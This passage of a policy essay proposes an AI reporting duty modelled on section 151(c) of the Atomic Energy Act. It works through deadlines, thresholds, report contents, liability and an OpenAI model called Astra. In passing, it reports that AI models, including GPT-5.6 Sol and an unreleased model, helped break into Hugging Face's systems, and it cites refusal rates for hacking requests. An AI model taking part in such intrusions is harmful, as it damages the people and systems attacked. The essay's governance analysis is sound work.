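The table compares the main terms of section 151(c) with a version that would fit AI. The numbers are choices that Congress or an agency could adjust.

| Section 151(c) | AI version |
|---|---|
| Any person who has made or makes | Any person who trains or modifies a model, or demonstrates a training method, including by running an AI system |
| An invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy | A model that reaches a dangerous level on an official test, or a method that needs a fifth or less of the computing power of the best published method |
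| First discovers or first has reason to believe | First gets a test result at that level, or first cannot rule out that the model has reached it |
| 180 days | For a model, a short notice in 72 hours and a full report in 14 days; for a method, 14 days, or before publication if sooner |
| Complete description | Test results, safeguards, access and dates, but not the training recipe or the weights |
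| No report needed if a patent application describes it | No exception |

The patent exception works for nuclear inventions because the Patent Office passes applications to DOE. The Patent Office has no comparable duty to refer AI applications to a safety agency. AI companies also usually keep their training methods secret, and they would not patent a dangerous capability.

### A deadline that leaves time to act

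Officials who learn of a model like Astra need time to test it, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, and check that nobody can steal the weights. Executive Order 14409 and the American AI Security Act both allow 30 days for a government review. OpenAI, which had complete access to the model, took 25 days to move from its first warning to a firm conclusion.

Each deadline in the next table runs from August 7. The last column assumes that officials would have 30 full days after the report before the company could release the model.

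| Time to report | Last day | Compared with the actual release | First possible release after a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | August 10, 2026 | 24 days before | September 10, 2026 |
| 7 days | August 14, 2026 | 20 days before | September 14, 2026 |
| 15 days | August 22, 2026 | 12 days before | September 22, 2026 |
| 30 days | September 6, 2026 | 3 days after | October 7, 2026 |
| 60 days, as in 1946 | October 6, 2026 | 33 days after | November 6, 2026 |
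| 180 days, as now | February 3, 2027 | 153 days after | March 6, 2027 |

Only 27 days passed between the warning and the release. Any deadline of 26 days or less would have brought the report in before release, but even a report on the first day would not have left time for a 30-day review. To leave time for one, a reporting duty would need a short waiting period before release, which section 151(c) lacks.

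Seventy-two hours is a reasonable limit for the first notice, because the company need only name the model, the capability and the planned release date. The full report could follow within 14 days, and the 30 days for review could run from the day officials received it. OpenAI could have released Astra on September 7 if it had sent the full report on August 7, or on September 21 if it had used all 14 days. The delay would have been four to eighteen days, depending on when it reported, which would give companies a reason to report quickly.

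A model can be dangerous before it is released. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was unreleased. The early notice therefore matters even if a company has no plans to release the model, because officials could ask how the company is containing it during tests.

### Who must report

A duty that covered only large developers would be easy to run. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* expects most early reports to come from five to ten companies. These companies also have lawyers who would know about the law, which most makers of vacuum pumps do not.

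The difficult case is a small laboratory with an efficient training method. Suppose developers normally need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with dangerous hacking ability, and six researchers with almost no revenue find a way to do it with 2 × 10²⁴. The run would be far below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and below the European Union's, so none of those laws would require anyone to report it.

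The laboratory could also afford the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,600 chips could train the laboratory's model in about 15 days. Buying them would cost around $50 million, but the laboratory could rent them for that period instead.

The duty should therefore apply to any person, as the nuclear duty does, with added requirements for large developers. A large developer would have to run the official tests at set times, while an individual or small laboratory would have to report only what it had found. Penalties could differ too. A large company could be fined for each day it was late, whatever its excuse, but prosecutors would have to show that an individual broke the law willfully.

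Very few of the people covered by a duty on "any person" will ever demonstrate a fivefold saving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend leading conferences. Millions more know the basics. The government's main problem would be making sure that the few who do make such a saving know about the law, which DOE has never managed well with nuclear inventors. The draft treaty sensibly has each country's agency keep in touch with researchers working close to restricted subjects and explain the rules to them. Cloud companies could also show a notice to customers who rent large numbers of chips.

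A company's report should count for everyone who worked on the discovery, a point that section 151(c) leaves unclear. An employee who thinks the company has stayed silent should be able to report instead.

American law would still not reach most laboratories abroad. If one of them found the same method, the US government would have to rely on its intelligence agencies or on a treaty.

### A capability, a method or both

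An AI law needs to cover both capabilities and methods. A duty covering only capabilities would have applied to Astra, because OpenAI measured what the model could do, but not to the six researchers, who had not yet trained a dangerous model. The researchers would have had to report under a duty covering only methods, but OpenAI might not have, because Astra's hacking ability may come as much from the size of its training as from any new idea.

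Reporting should begin at about the High capability level, with a waiting period only for models that might be Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High when it helped to break into Hugging Face's systems, so a duty that began at Critical would not have required the company to report Sol before the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that also played a key role.

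Officials, not companies, should set these levels, because a company that controls the definition can change what it has to report. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and announced in August that it would revise the framework. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would set the thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security experts.

The test for methods has to be numerical. "Useful in training dangerous models" would cover better cooling fans for chips, much as "useful in" covers stepladders under the nuclear law. A fivefold reduction in the computing power needed for training is large enough to put many more developers within reach of a dangerous model. A test set at that level would also cover a company that used such a reduction to train below the American thresholds.

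The comparison should be with the best published method, since a small laboratory cannot know what the large companies keep secret. Under this rule, a company would also owe a report if it made ten modest improvements without publishing them and together they cut the computing power it needs to a fifth, even though no single improvement qualified.

### "Reason to believe" when tests are uncertain

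OpenAI could be said to have had reason to believe that Astra was dangerous from any of several dates. It had test results a few days before August 6, reached its conclusion on August 6 or 7, and confirmed it on September 1. If the duty began only when the company was sure, a 72-hour notice would have been due on September 4, the day after release.

"Cannot rule out" is therefore a better standard than certainty, but nobody can rule out a dangerous ability in a model they have never tested. A law could deal with this by requiring tests that officials choose, both before a company lets a new model use tools on the company's own systems and before release. A score above the set level would start the 72 hours, even if the company disagreed about what the score meant. If the company concluded before then that it could not rule out the ability, the 72 hours would start at that point.

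For Astra, the reporting period would probably have started when the first high scores came in, a few days before the announcement. OpenAI could not have delayed the start by waiting to hold a meeting. A developer also could not avoid the duty by declining to test.

Some notices would be false alarms. A model might score well because it had seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The company could say so in its full report and withdraw the notice if better tests cleared the model. A mistaken notice would take a few days' work, and it would not delay a company that had not planned to release the model in the next month.

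An experiment is the best trigger for the duty to report a training method. In its 1972 notice on isotope separation, the AEC asked researchers to contact it once they had demonstrated a process, and the same approach would suit the six researchers. Suppose they get the first promising result on February 1, 2027 and repeat it on February 12. If the law counted a repeated result as a demonstration, they would have until February 26 to report. They would have to report even though they could not be certain that the method would work in a large training run.

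### What a complete description would include

Section 151(c) requires a description complete enough to explain the invention. An equally complete description of Astra might contain the weights or the full recipe for training it. Either would let a thief build or run a model that can break into well-protected systems, so the government should not collect them routinely.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets sensible limits on what a report about capabilities should contain. The report would identify the developer and the model, give the results of all relevant tests, describe the safeguards and state how much computing power the developer used and where. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because competitors and criminals would want them.

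The main results in OpenAI's September 1 account are for Astra with the access given to trusted security specialists, not the version ordinary users get. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, and Sol refused 59 percent. A report to the government should include both the attack results and the refusal rates. The attack results alone might lead an official to exaggerate the danger to the public, but without them the official might miss what would happen if someone stole the weights.

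The report should also give the date the developer first had the result, the people and companies with access to the model, and the planned release date, all of which invention reports omit. Officials could then tell whether the report was on time and how long they had to respond.

A report on a training method must say something about the method, or officials would learn only that it exists. The six researchers could report how much computing power the method saves, the sizes of model they tested, how many people know about it and whether they plan to publish. They would keep the full details, under security rules, unless an official with the right clearance needed to examine them. Inspectors could examine them at the laboratory.

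Testers can examine a model on the developer's own machines, as the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would. Letting DOE demand the weights, as the Senate's AI Risk Evaluation Act would, is riskier than testing the model there.

### When an AI system makes the discovery

Astra discovered two previously unknown browser flaws. OpenAI said it was telling the software's maintainers, which is the right response to an ordinary flaw. If every such flaw also had to go to the government, a model this capable could produce more reports than 15 officials could read. The duty should cover the ability to find flaws and leave individual flaws to the existing disclosure system.

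A training method is different. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a company sets an AI agent to look for ways to train models with less computing power. On March 4 the agent records an experiment that reached the usual score with an eighth of the usual computing power. An engineer first reads the record on April 12.

Section 151(c) leaves it unclear whether anyone has "made" a discovery that an AI agent finds. The AI equivalent would treat the discovery as the work of whoever ran the system. A company that assigns research to an agent should also have to check the results, so the 14 days should start when the agent records them. The report would then be due on March 18. If the period began when the engineer read the record, the report would be due on April 26, and a company could gain time by leaving its agents' results unread.

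This rule would be unfair if the discovery came up by accident, for example in a customer's private conversation with a chatbot. In that case the company's reporting period should begin only when an employee notices the discovery or a monitoring system flags it. OpenAI's current monitoring would not help much, because it is not designed to detect useful ideas. OpenAI says it monitors for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

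### Objections

The easiest objection is that the duty would be too broad, because the nuclear duty covers so much. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that vague definitions lead companies afraid of penalties to report everything, as has happened with the national tip line for child abuse images, and companies afraid of losing legal protection to report too little. Numerical thresholds would reduce both problems. They would also miss some dangerous work, such as a method that saves just under four-fifths, but an agency could lower the threshold if such cases became common.

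Companies will also worry about trade secrets. An AI law could copy most of section 151(e), the confidentiality rule for invention reports, but leave out its exception for "special circumstances". It should also bar the government from using reports to improve its own models or help a rival supplier. The 2024 proposal would have agencies state that they do not want to know how a company achieved a capability. That would reassure companies, but officials would have no way to understand the six researchers' method.

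Hackers can steal files from even an honest agency, as the Congressional Research Service has warned. No rule can remove that risk, which is the main reason to leave recipes and weights with the developer. Hackers who got in would still learn which companies had dangerous models and when they planned to release them, though they could learn much of that from the companies' own announcements, as with Astra.

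The strongest objection is that the duty would discourage research and achieve little. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulating ideas would be extremely difficult, stifle useful work and invite abuse by governments. It adds that breakthroughs leak quickly and that other researchers can often reproduce them from very little information. The paper accepts such rules only for a few very dangerous subjects.

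These points count more heavily against secrecy than against reporting. Under the reporting duty alone, the six researchers could publish their method the day after they reported it, and no official could stop them. The government would learn of the method only slightly before everyone else, but early enough to begin testing what it makes possible. The researchers might still object on First Amendment grounds to giving notice before publication, though a court would probably accept such a rule more readily than the order against *The Progressive*.

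Leaks limit the value of a report. If rivals reproduce a method within months, the warning is useful only for those months. But the paper also observes that leading companies already publish less about their improvements. Officials can no longer count on learning about new methods from journals, as they once did, which strengthens the case for asking companies to report them.

OpenAI could not rely on the Fifth Amendment to withhold a report. The amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases, but companies do not have this right.

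A researcher working alone could try to refuse to report by invoking the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In Marchetti v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler who refused to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. In California v. Byers (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, partly because the law applied to drivers in general and not to a group suspected of crime. Training AI models is legal, so a duty to report looks more like the rule for drivers.

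That could change if a country adopted MIRI's draft and made prohibited research a crime. A researcher who accidentally discovered a forbidden method would then have to hand over evidence of their own possible offense. The government would probably have to promise not to use the report against the person who sent it, which would also make the draft's provision for "inadvertent" discoveries work much better.

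### The 1961 rule on accident reports

Developers may fear lawsuits more than prosecution. Congress dealt with a similar fear in 1961, when the law that gave section 151(c) its present wording also added section 190 to the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 190, if the AEC required a company with a nuclear license to report an incident, people suing for damages over that incident could not use the report as evidence.

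The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first considered a version of the bill under which no such report could be "admitted as evidence or used" in a damages suit. The section in the U.S. Code today bars only its admission as evidence, so an injured person's lawyers might be able to use a report to find witnesses and documents even though they could not show it to a jury.

Section 190 protects the report but not the facts in it. If a reactor leaked, a neighbor could still prove the leak with the plant's instrument readings, its maintenance records and the testimony of its workers. Licensees could write frankly to the AEC without creating a confession that plaintiffs could use against them, and people who had suffered harm kept most of their evidence.

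The rule covers only reports that the agency requires, so a company that volunteers information gets no protection. It covers incidents, not inventions. It applies to damages suits and does not stop the government from using a report in a prosecution or to suspend a license.

An AI law could adapt the rule in three ways. First, it should cover reports of capabilities. If Astra helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want to show a jury that OpenAI had warned the government about that ability. If the report could be used in court, a company would have reason to describe the danger as vaguely as possible. If the report were protected, the lawyers could still use the company's test records and emails to prove what it knew.

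Second, protection should extend to voluntary reports, including those from small laboratories unsure whether the law covers them. This would matter even more if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A developer that reported its agent had broken into a company's computers would then be disclosing conduct for which it owed damages.

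Third, the law should say what happens in suits by the government. California is suing OpenAI for civil penalties and court orders, not for damages, so a rule worded like section 190 would not keep a report out of that case. This is probably the right result, because if regulators could not use reports, a company could protect itself from enforcement by reporting early.

Protection should also depend on the report being honest and on time. An AI law could deny protection to a developer that reported late or left out a material fact, as the Atomic Energy Act denies awards to inventors who did not report. A company in OpenAI's position on August 7 would then have had a practical reason to send the notice by August 10.
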